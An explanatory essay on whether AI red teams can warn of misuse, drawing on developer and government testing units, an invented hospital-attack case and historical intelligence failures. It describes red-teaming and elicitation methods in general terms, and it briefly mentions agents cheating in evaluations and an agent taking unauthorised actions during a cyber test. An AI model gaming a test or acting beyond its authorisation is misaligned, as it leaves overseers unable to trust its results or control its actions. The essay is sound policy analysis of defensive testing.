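# Can dedicated offensive units give early warning of AI misuse?

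## What an offensive unit does and what counts as a warning

An offensive unit is a standing team authorised to attempt attacks in order to learn what an adversary could do. Armies have long staged exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and large companies pay hackers to try to break into their networks. Since about 2023, AI developers and governments have set up similar teams for AI models, the trained systems underneath products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These teams try to get a new model to help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, under controlled conditions and ideally before the model is released to the public. They hope to learn what criminals or hostile states might do with it early enough for somebody to prepare. Misuse here means deliberate harmful use of an AI system by a person, group or state.

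Ordinary product testers check that a model works for its customers and refuses the requests it should. An offensive unit often wants to test the model without those refusals, because a determined attacker will look for a way around them.

Threat intelligence analysts study real attackers through break-ins and captured tools, so they report what has already happened. An offensive unit reports what could happen, which makes its findings earlier but harder to check. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, concedes that there is still little threat intelligence on how real attackers use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Fabian runs the teams that attack Google's own networks, and recommends that such teams build an attacking agent themselves, piece by piece, and use it to attack their own organisation. The unit would then be filling a gap in the evidence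 with results from an attacker it made, and much of the dispute over offensive units is about whether such results anticipate real attacks or only reflect what the unit invented.

### The main AI units in late 2026

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a Frontier Red Team ("frontier" models are the most capable of their day). The team's page, *Frontier Red Team*, describes its job as testing the full extent of current capabilities, anticipating "what comes next" and turning the findings into evidence for decision-makers. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) describes a technical group inside both the policy and research organisations that studies questions ranging from bioweapons to whether a model could fly drones. Some of the work goes directly to defenders. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers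 at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant.

OpenAI calls the equivalent work Preparedness. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's 2023 framework created a dedicated team and a process to track, evaluate and forecast catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed the focus to three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach. CIOL's *OpenAI Seeks Head of Preparedness as AI Risks Move Center Stage* reports that the advertised role covers evaluations, threat models and coordinating countermeasures, so one office both runs the tests and arranges the response.

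Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations", meant to be run often enough to give the company notice before a model becomes dangerous. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), uses thresholds, which are capability levels fixed in advance whose crossing should trigger a stated response. The main ones are "Critical Capability Levels". Google sets an "alert threshold" below each, meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff carry out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update but objected that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

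That objection is a large part of why governments also have units. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak created the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. AISI depends on developers submitting models voluntarily, though a minister has declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent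 Security Incidents* (2026).

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had a worse year. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) then cited reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and no permanent leader, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. It is now called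 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST is still taking public comments, until February 2027, on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with AI than with the resources they already had.

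Classified testing is separate. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, requires the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a secret benchmark of cyber capability and a threshold for "covered frontier models". Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the voluntary testing framework, which the White House finalised in August, was still unpublished in September.

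All of these bodies combine offensive work with other tasks, such as writing standards, studying safeguards and building defensive tools, so it is hard to say how much of their effort goes into attempting attacks.

### One finding, from threat model to action

Take an invented case. A company plans to release a model on 1 May, and in February its offensive unit starts work.

The members begin with a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and how they would do it. They choose a small ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) with modest skills and an interest in hospitals. Google sets its critical levels in a similar way, by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and working out the minimal set of capabilities each requires. This approach depends on foreseeing the threat. If the real danger is a kind of fraud that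 nobody in the unit has thought of, the unit can do everything else well and still miss it.

The unit then designs the task. It builds a cyber range, a simulated computer network for trying out attacks, that resembles a hospital's network. The AI model has to get from one ordinary staff account to the patient records. No security staff watch this range, which matters more for some attackers than for others. Fabian argues that highly targeted attackers hesitate to hand critical steps to an unpredictable agent because noise could make them lose expensive tools or hard-won access, while ransomware groups want volume and speed and will accept some clumsiness. An unguarded range is therefore a fairer test of what a ransomware group would do than of what a foreign spy service would do.

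Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, training and computing budget. On a small budget, the model succeeds in one run out of 20. With better tools and ten times the computing, it succeeds in nine out of 20. If the unit had stopped early, it would have reported that the model was nearly harmless. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) covers a July 2026 briefing in which AISI warned that low-budget evaluations can understate what a model can do, and that the most informative ones may be expensive. Google also acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do.

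The result still needs interpreting. Nine out of 20 is 45 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. The model may also have cheated, perhaps by finding an answer that somebody left on the range. NIST lists a CAISI research post on agents that cheat in evaluations. Agents can also take unauthorised actions during a test, and the AI Security Institute has published an incident report about this happening in one of its own routine cyber evaluations.

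The unit then has to estimate when other people will have the capability. The gang will most likely get it from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, including to remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models (those available only through their developers) released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Counting four to seven months from 1 May, the unit expects an open equivalent between 1 September and 1 December. This estimate could easily be wrong, because the gap may keep shrinking, or a gang may use prompts to get past the released model's safeguards in May and not need an open one.

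On 1 April the head of the unit briefs the official responsible for hospital cybersecurity, which turns the unit's finding into a warning. A warning is a judgement about a coming danger, delivered to someone who can act on it while action still helps, so even an alarming score in a technical appendix does not qualify. At this step the message can go to the wrong office or be too vague to use. Secrecy can also stop it, because a hospital cannot act on a result that stays in a classified file.

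The last step is to act on the warning. The official needs six months to get the hospitals' defences repaired, so the work would finish on 1 October. If attacks began as soon as an open model arrived, the lead time, which is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of, would be between five and eight months. The repairs might therefore finish two months early or one month late. With the wider gap of 2025, the earliest date for attacks would have been 1 November, and the same repairs would have been in time. The unit's work is the same in both cases, so the risk of finishing late comes only from the faster spread of capability.

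The developer has to act on a warning too, but news that rivals have caught up can give it a reason to go ahead with a release, even though that news is bad for the hospitals. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If equally capable models with few safeguards are already available, the release adds little risk.

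### Four forecasts that people confuse

The unit's briefing could contain any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Forecast | In the hospital case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | The unreleased model can break into the simulated hospital now | Repeated runs with strong elicitation |
| Future capability | The company's next model will do it more reliably and at lower cost | The same test on the next model |
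| Hostile access | Ransomware gangs will have an equally able model by December | Tests of open-weight models, or proof that gangs have got past a closed model's safeguards |
| Harmful use | Gangs will use such a model against hospitals | Investigations of real attacks |

Published statements often move between measuring capability, forecasting hostile access and predicting harmful use. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported "early warning" signs of rapid progress in cybersecurity and biology, but added that the company's models still fell short of the thresholds for substantially elevated national security risk. This measures present capability and suggests something about future capability, but it does not predict what criminals will do. In August 2026, Fabian went further and forecast hostile access, expecting open-weight models to match that month's frontier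 models in cybersecurity within six to 12 months. Fabian also predicted harmful use, such as fraud in which an agent builds up a victim's trust over a long period, based on intelligence that the same article acknowledges is limited.

A warning that depends on several forecasts is less certain than any one of them. Suppose the unit is 90 percent sure that the model could do the same in a real hospital. If it could, the unit sees an 80 percent chance that gangs will have an equally capable model by December, and if they do, a 30 percent chance that one of them will use it on a hospital within a year. The chance of harm by this route is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22 percent. An official who remembers only the 90 percent would overestimate the danger about fourfold.

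### Capability, intent and the two kinds of warning

Capability is what a model can do, alone or with a user and tools, when someone tries to get it to do so. Intent is what a person, group or state means to do. An offensive unit's tests measure capability almost exclusively, since the only people attempting the attack are employees doing their job. Capability can affect intent, because an attack that becomes easier may tempt people who would not have tried it before, but a test cannot measure that temptation.

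Intelligence services also separate strategic from tactical warning. A strategic warning is notice that a kind of danger is growing, such as "Ransomware gangs will probably have this capability by winter." It comes months or years ahead, early enough to change budgets, laws or designs. A tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is close or under way, with some idea of the target and the time, such as "This gang is inside that hospital's network tonight." That kind of warning will almost always come from threat intelligence or the hospital's own monitoring, so it would be unfair to blame an offensive unit for not providing it.

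Warning analysts link the two with a method called indications and warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it to AI systems that escape human control, which is a different danger from misuse, but the method also works for misuse. Analysts first list indicators, the signs they would expect to see if the danger were growing, and then look for indications, documented evidence that those signs have appeared. The institute's scale runs from level 0, where nothing has been observed, to level 5, where control has fundamentally failed. Evidence seen only in research or controlled tests counts as level 1, and level 2 requires either isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that agree. On such a scale, a single result from an offensive unit ranks near the bottom, however dramatic, and ranks higher when other researchers find the same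 thing or somebody is attacked.

People who accept these definitions still disagree about whether offensive units are worth having. The units' strongest supporters hold that nobody understands an attack well enough to warn of it until they have tried to build it. Sceptics think institutions usually already have the warnings they need but fail to heed them, so another source would help little. Critics of the units argue that people whose job is to find threats will exaggerate them, and may even create them. Advocates of net assessment, the long-term comparison of rival sides' strengths and weaknesses, say that an attack's importance is hard to judge without also judging how defenders will respond.

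## The case for building the attack first

People can only guess what attacks a model could carry out until somebody tries to make it do one, and supporters of offensive units think that even specialists guess badly. Their best recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Mythos Preview carried out an attack on a widely used browser component that the security researcher Seunghyun Lee and another expert had once discussed and quickly dismissed as too complex. The model had no public description of the technique to copy.

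Lee helped create ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known, already repaired software flaw. Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this under the same conditions, though one did it twice with its own special tooling. On a larger test, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 of 898 tasks, against 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Both tests supply the flaw, so they don't measure the ability to find one, and ExploitGym's standard version switches off some of the usual defences. Still, February's best models could barely build such attacks even with most defences disabled, so anyone judging by them would have badly underestimated what models could do by April.

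A developer can also run its tests before anyone else has the model. Toby Shevlane and colleagues built on this in a 2023 proposal. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or manipulation, and use the results to decide how to train, release and secure their models and what to tell policymakers. Anthropic did something close to this with Mythos Preview. Its staff found in internal testing that the model could link several steps into a complete attack, and Cheng and colleagues call the model's skill at building attacks a primary motivation for the restricted release. No public benchmark was then hard enough to measure that skill, so outsiders working from published tests could not have given the same warning. The company let selected defenders use the model first, and in May the team expected comparable models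 to be widely available within six to 12 months.

This advantage covers only the employer's own models. If a rival is ahead in some area, the unit finds out when everybody else does.

Supporters also think a demonstration moves officials in a way that argument cannot, because a working attack is harder to dismiss than a report on what might happen. Anthropic hopes its team's evidence will speed up coordination on AI safety. Critics suspect the units of exaggerating, but supporters can point to a case from 1997 in which the danger was real and officials had been ignoring it.

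### Eligible Receiver 97

Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan had commanded an Air Force centre whose technicians kept catching hackers in military networks, but few senior officers cared. After he became director of the National Security Agency, he proposed that the next Eligible Receiver, an annual exercise held by the Pentagon's Joint Staff, include a real attack on the military's own computers.

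*Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that getting permission took a year. The Pentagon's general counsel needed convincing that hacking military computers was legal, even as a test. NSA lawyers found a 1990 presidential directive that allowed it with the defense secretary's written consent, which William Perry gave.

The NSA's red team of 25 people could use only commercially available equipment and software, not the agency's secret tools. Almost nobody else could know about the exercise, and an NSA lawyer approved every step. The ban on secret tools mattered most for the argument because it made the team a fair stand-in for an ordinary adversary and stopped officers from blaming their defeat on the NSA's brilliance. The team did have plenty of time to prepare. Kaplan says it had three and a half months to study the networks.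 In the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), John Campbell, the Air Force general who handled the follow-up, remembered about six.

Only part of the Eligible Receiver 97 exercise was real. In the first phase, the red team played North Korean and Iranian hackers attacking electricity and emergency phone lines in eight American cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The declassified briefing slides in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* label this phase "simulated", though based on weaknesses that assessors had identified. The second phase was a real intrusion into the military's networks. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) uses newly released documents to describe a third phase, in which role-players hijacked a ship and staged hostage-takings. Press accounts soon blurred the difference between the real and simulated attacks. The Irish Times'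 *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reported that the NSA teams had shown they could cut off power in several cities, but they had only an informed scenario for the power grid.

The organisers set aside two weeks from 9 June 1997, and the red team needed four days. On the first day it got into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, and others had passwords like "12345". The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate held out longest, until a team member phoned its office posing as technical support and somebody gave him the password. In most places the team left only a marker to prove it had been there, but in some it altered messages, sent false ones and deleted files. Kaplan found only one person in the Defense Department who responded effectively, a technical officer with a Marine unit in the Pacific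 who took a server offline. The team also found real intruders and traced them to French internet addresses.

The best evidence that demonstrations persuade is the exercise's effect on one official, John Hamre. A few weeks before the exercise, when Hamre was about to become deputy defense secretary, Minihan gave a briefing on the same threat. "Ken, you're giving me a headache," Hamre replied. Later that summer Hamre saw the results, including photographs of password lists and recordings of officers reading their passwords to strangers, and asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, but nobody was. Hamre had taken up the new post by then and was partly responsible for the problem, so the demonstration may not fully explain the change.

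Some repairs began at once. The heavily redacted slides in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* indicate that the NSA soon gave about 80 percent of its list of weaknesses to the agency that ran the department's networks. Specialists were also due to visit the affected commands from 23 June to 3 July.

The Pentagon was much slower to settle who was in charge. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified military systems, according to an FBI memo published by the National Security Archive (2023). Investigators code-named the case Solar Sunrise and suspected Iraq, partly because the intrusions passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of Iraq's few gateways to the internet. The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California and a teenager in Israel who guided them.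 "Everything we learned in Eligible Receiver, we relearned in Solar Sunrise," Hamre told reporters.

The exercise had forecast the attackers' methods and the defenders' response well. The teenagers used widely available tools, as the red team had, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the intrusions had confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system and the difficulty of tracing an attack to its source. But the hostile states in the scenario did not appear. In his Senate testimony that June, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, Minihan (1998) defined a threat as capability plus intention, and said the exercise had shown that fewer than 30 people with a nominal amount of money could do considerable damage. His definition could explain why the exercise was wrong about the attackers, since the red team had tested only capability.

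### Who gets the credit for the task force

The Joint Chiefs ordered the creation of a Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense on 23 July 1998, according to the official history by its successor, JTF-GNO. It began work on 30 December with a staff of about two dozen and later grew into US Cyber Command. The order came 13 months after the exercise, which supporters of offensive units often credit for the task force and what it became, and only five months after the real intrusions.

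Campbell, the task force's first commander, gave the exercise most of the credit for the force's creation. In Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999), Campbell said the force grew out of Eligible Receiver and that Solar Sunrise reinforced the lesson. In 2012 Campbell called the exercise "the whole reason" the force existed. Campbell was close to the events, but had also led the review of the exercise and misremembered some details. For example, Campbell said Hamre authorised the red team as deputy secretary, but Hamre took that office only after the exercise ended.

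Documents from 1998 credit the two events more evenly. Healey's *Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force* (1998), an internal Air Force paper from October, cites both as showing that nobody had central control. The Department of Defense's public announcement, *Joint Task Force on Computer Network Defense Now Operational* (1998), credits "defense exercises and real world events". Pentagon officials called the pair a "one-two punch".

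| Change | Date | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| NSA passes on its list of weaknesses and specialists brief the commands | June to August 1997 | The exercise |
| Staff keep a 24-hour watch, repair systems at risk and add intrusion detection | February 1998 | The real intrusions |
| President Clinton issues a directive on protecting critical infrastructure | May 1998 | Both, along with a presidential commission's report |
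| The Joint Chiefs order the task force | July 1998 | Both |

The official history attributes the presidential directive to the exercise alone, but it wrongly dates the directive to October 1997, before the Solar Sunrise intrusions. Clinton issued it in May 1998, after the intrusions, so they could have influenced it too.

The red-team exercise exposed the gap and got Campbell working on it, and the Solar Sunrise intrusions then made delay harder to defend. Nobody can know whether the task force would have existed without the intrusions. The armed services resisted the task force even after both events. The Navy objected that Air Force officers would hold the top two posts, and regional commanders saw outside control of their networks as meddling. The services also blocked a proposal to give the task force a bigger role in red teaming.

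The precedent is strong evidence that a demonstration can win over a senior official and start repairs within weeks, but it has limits as a guide to AI. Hamre helped to run the organisation that the red team had broken into, whereas an AI unit often has to persuade a government about hospitals and power companies that the government does not own. The tools the NSA used were also already on sale, so nobody had to predict when an enemy would get them. A unit testing an unreleased model has to predict when an enemy will get comparable tools, and building the attack first may not help much with that.

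### The Soviet atomic bomb

In the late 1940s, nobody knew more about making atomic bombs than the Americans, who had built and used them in 1945. The scientists who tracked the Soviet programme for the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) included many veterans of the wartime bomb project. If building a weapon teaches people to predict when a rival will have it, these veterans should have been able to predict when the Soviets would have the bomb.

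Their first estimate, in October 1946, was that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The July 1948 memorandum reproduced as Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gives mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. A joint committee of the CIA, the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission reported again on 1 July 1949. The State Department's covering note repeats mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, and Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* gives the committee's most probable date as mid-1953.

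The CIA sent out the same projection on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. The test came about ten months before the earliest date the analysts had thought possible and nearly four years before mid-1953, the date they thought most likely. In September, three days before President Truman announced the test, CIA analysts produced another paper with the mid-1953 date. By then the agency's director had already told Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific and had given an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis.

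Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb became more precise but less accurate with analysis. One reason was that the analysts assumed the Soviets would progress at the American pace. In June 1947 they supposed that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. From this they calculated that the earliest date for a Soviet bomb was January 1950.

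The American pace was the wrong guide to how fast a second country could build a bomb. The Soviets knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. They also had help from German scientists, an American technical history published in 1945, and information from spies inside the American project. As late as 1950, CIA analysts believed that the spying had not helped the Soviets.

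American experience also misled the analysts about what the Soviets needed. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, and the analysts assumed that a country without such rich ore would move slowly. The Soviets made do with ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium, some of it from deposits in the Ural Mountains that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of. People who have built something one way can easily assume that everyone else will need the same things they did.

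An AI developer can make the same mistakes. Its own schedule includes dead ends that a rival may avoid, and once it announces what a model can do, every rival knows the goal is reachable. A successful test attack also doesn't show how much computing power, data or talent a rival has. To estimate how long a rival will take to catch up, the developer needs separate evidence about that rival, such as the AI Security Institute's repeated comparisons of open-weight and closed models.

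Supporters reasonably reply that building an attack still teaches you what to watch for. The same history supports this. From December 1946, a source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. This would have meant nothing to most people, but the CIA's specialists knew that calcium this pure could be used to make uranium metal and that no other industry needed so much of it. Shipping papers later showed three railway cars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant.

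The specialists worked out that this much calcium could support the production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than their estimate of Soviet ore reserves would allow. Although they had recognised that calcium was the right sign to watch, they trusted the ore estimate, discounted the calcium and failed to change the date.

Similarly, in July 1949 the joint committee had evidence that the Soviets had finished a plant apparently designed to extract plutonium for a bomb, and it took this into account when it set mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. But the State Department added in its covering note that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, "as we did during the war". American experience had helped the analysts recognise the plant, but it had also given them a less alarming explanation for it.

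AI units can monitor their rivals far more easily than the CIA could, because they can test a rival's model themselves. Anthropic reports that GLM-5.3, which its developer released without meaningful safeguards, is highly capable of building complete cyberattacks on its own, as is Mythos Preview. But outsiders can usually run such tests only after a model is released. Like the radioactivity detected in September 1949, the results show that a rival already has the capability, which is too late for a defender who needs six months to prepare. To warn earlier, a unit would have to use what it learned from building the attack to identify earlier signs, such as a rival's model completing a step that previous models failed at. It would also have to decide in advance how much each sign should change its forecast, so that nobody could dismiss the sign when it appeared.

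## The case that institutions miss warnings they already hold

The CIA's analysts noticed the Bitterfeld calcium and knew what it was for, but they did not change their estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Sceptics of offensive units think that when warning fails, someone in the institution usually has the right evidence, but analysts misread it or the officials who receive their report set it aside. If so, a government that funds an offensive unit would be buying more evidence of a kind it already fails to use.

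*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes the puzzle that major intelligence failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand.

### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), a researcher at the American defence institute RAND, explained how Japan could surprise the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. She borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is evidence of the danger that is really coming, but before the event it looks much like noise, which is all the evidence that is irrelevant, contradictory or points to some other danger.

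In 1941, signs of the coming attack on Pearl Harbor were mixed with plenty of noise. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions intelligence suggesting that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in the harbour, which looks damning now, but it was also collecting reports on ships in other ports. The US Navy lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers in early December, but it had lost track of them before when they were in home waters.

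When attacks are rare, even a good warning sign is usually a false alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sign appears before 80 percent of attacks and in only 5 percent of quiet weeks, and that the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 200. When the sign appears, the chance of an attack rises to only about 7 percent, because most of the signs come from the many quiet weeks. A second, independent sign of the same quality raises it to about 56 percent, if somebody puts the two together. But an officer who thinks such an attack is nearly impossible, say 1 in 20,000, would put the chance at about 1 percent after seeing both signs.

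Many American officials, like that officer, found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary will reason as you would. Japan's leaders hoped to negotiate peace after some quick conquests, and thought it would be worse to wait while an American oil embargo weakened them.

False alarms had also made people less responsive to warnings. In June 1940 the Army in Hawaii went on full alert against a raid that never came. Secrecy kept people from putting the evidence together, as the Hoover Institution notes in its discussion of Wohlstetter's book. Only a handful of officials in Washington were allowed to read the decoded messages, and the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, were not among them. The secrecy was understandable, since Japan would have changed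 its codes if it had learned that the Americans could read them.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, thought the greater danger was "a poverty of expectations", a preoccupation with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. This is a problem for the sceptics, because an offensive unit exists partly to widen the range of dangers people expect.

### Why Betts thought failure was inevitable

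The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge, and reforms decay. He blamed leaders more than analysts. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so more accurate estimates would not solve the problem.

Betts also reviewed the usual remedies and found that they were impractical or created new problems. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) summarises many of their drawbacks.

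| Remedy | What reformers hope for | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | No threat slips through | It is expensive, and when every threat looks serious people stop reacting to the real ones |
| Have rival analysts argue in front of the leader | The leader hears dissent | The leader may pick whichever view suits existing policy |
| Appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the consensus | Somebody tests the assumptions | Colleagues know the dissent is compulsory and discount it, and may start discounting sincere dissent too |
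| Merge agencies | The evidence is in one place | Rivalries grow back and the cuts create new gaps |
| Teach leaders about their own biases | They read reports more fairly | Few leaders have the time or interest |

Betts classed rewards and penalties for analysts as a mixed blessing. Analysts will warn about everything if they are punished for missing an attack, and will keep quiet if they are punished for false alarms.

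Reformers have also demanded opposite things at different times. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), Betts recalled in a later book that overseers called for more information sharing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A decade earlier, they had called for tighter restrictions because the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had been selling secrets to Moscow.

Some of Betts's best evidence is in a footnote about the reforms proposed in Israel after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. They included an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, stronger civilian analysis and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had, or had recently had, an equivalent of each, and its agencies had also failed to foresee the war.

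But Betts's thesis that failures are inevitable means only that some will always happen. It is compatible with a reform that prevents half of them, which would obviously be worth having. Betts himself told the US Army War College's War Room podcast that successes, such as thwarted attacks, are far more numerous than failures and attract less attention. His argument is a good reason not to promise that an offensive unit will end surprise, but it doesn't rule out that such a unit would help.

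### When warnings do work

Cynthia Grabo, a long-serving American warning analyst, was less resigned than Betts. She held that a warning does not exist until a policymaker knows he has received it. She advised analysts to go back over months of material instead of chasing the latest report, and to repeat a warning rather than bury it in a long paper. She also advised them to give experienced dissenters a proper hearing, since in past crises a minority inside each agency had often made the most accurate judgements.

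Grabo's main example was China's entry into the Korean War. American forces first detected Chinese troops in late October 1950. On 15 November the committee responsible for warning gave what Grabo considered a substantial, if imperfect, warning of a major Chinese intervention. General Douglas MacArthur's forces kept advancing towards the Chinese border with no defences prepared, and the Chinese launched their main offensive on 26 November. Grabo thought a single staff officer who convinced MacArthur in time could have changed the outcome, whatever the analysts in Washington wrote. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites similar findings about Korea, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In each case, the warning contradicted a policy that leaders were pursuing.

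Much of this literature is about disasters, so readers can easily conclude that warnings never work. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a retired naval intelligence officer, compared failures with successes. He found that imagination and better analysis mattered less than precise, tactical intelligence about the attack and a leader willing to act on it.

At the Battle of Midway, one of Dahl's cases, the warning was specific and the commander was receptive. In spring 1942, codebreakers in Hawaii worked out where the Japanese fleet would strike next and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, believed them despite doubts in Washington, and his carriers were waiting. Nimitz may have been so receptive because Pearl Harbor had happened only six months earlier.

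*Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compares the 1941 attack with the Cuban missile crisis, in which American analysts also missed warnings they already held. In September 1962, despite many reports of suspicious cargo, they judged that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would be out of keeping with Soviet practice. On 14 October a spy plane photographed the launch sites, and President Kennedy began planning a response within two days. This one additional source helped enormously because it was so specific.

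Dahl's finding seriously challenges the sceptics, but it also gives little support to offensive units. A unit can rarely name an attacker or a date, but it can describe precisely the method of attack and the weakness it exploits, so the useful historical cases are those in which the defenders already knew the method. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) distinguishes three steps that have to go right: the analysis, the communication of the warning, and its reception by decision-makers. The cases below failed at different steps.

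### The carrier raid of 1932

In February 1932 the US Army and Navy held a joint exercise to test Hawaii's defences. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, who commanded the attacking carriers, took the *Saratoga* and the *Lexington* through bad weather to the north of Oahu. At dawn on Sunday 7 February he launched 152 aircraft, which surprised the defenders and made mock attacks on the airfields and the harbour. When the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor almost ten years later, they also came from the north on a Sunday morning.

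Both services had the result, but they officially concluded that carriers probably could not raid Oahu against strong defending aircraft without suffering serious losses. Many senior officers still saw battleships as the core of the fleet and carriers as their scouts. The raid was also simulated, which left room to dispute how much damage real bombs would have done.

The Navy still recognized the danger in 1941. In January Navy Secretary Frank Knox listed air bombing first among the dangers to the fleet at Pearl Harbor. In March the air commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, described a dawn raid from carriers that might arrive without warning. They wanted patrols in every direction but had too few planes to keep them up.

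On 27 November Washington sent Kimmel a "war warning" that named targets in the Philippines and South-East Asia. Kimmel asked his war plans officer about the chances of a surprise air attack on Hawaii, and the officer said there were none. Short was more worried about sabotage and had his planes parked close together so they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack a radar crew reported a large formation of aircraft, and the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

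The defenders had a written account of the method but no longer believed in it. They firmly expected Japan to strike south, towards the oil and rubber it needed. They were partly right, since Japan attacked there as well.

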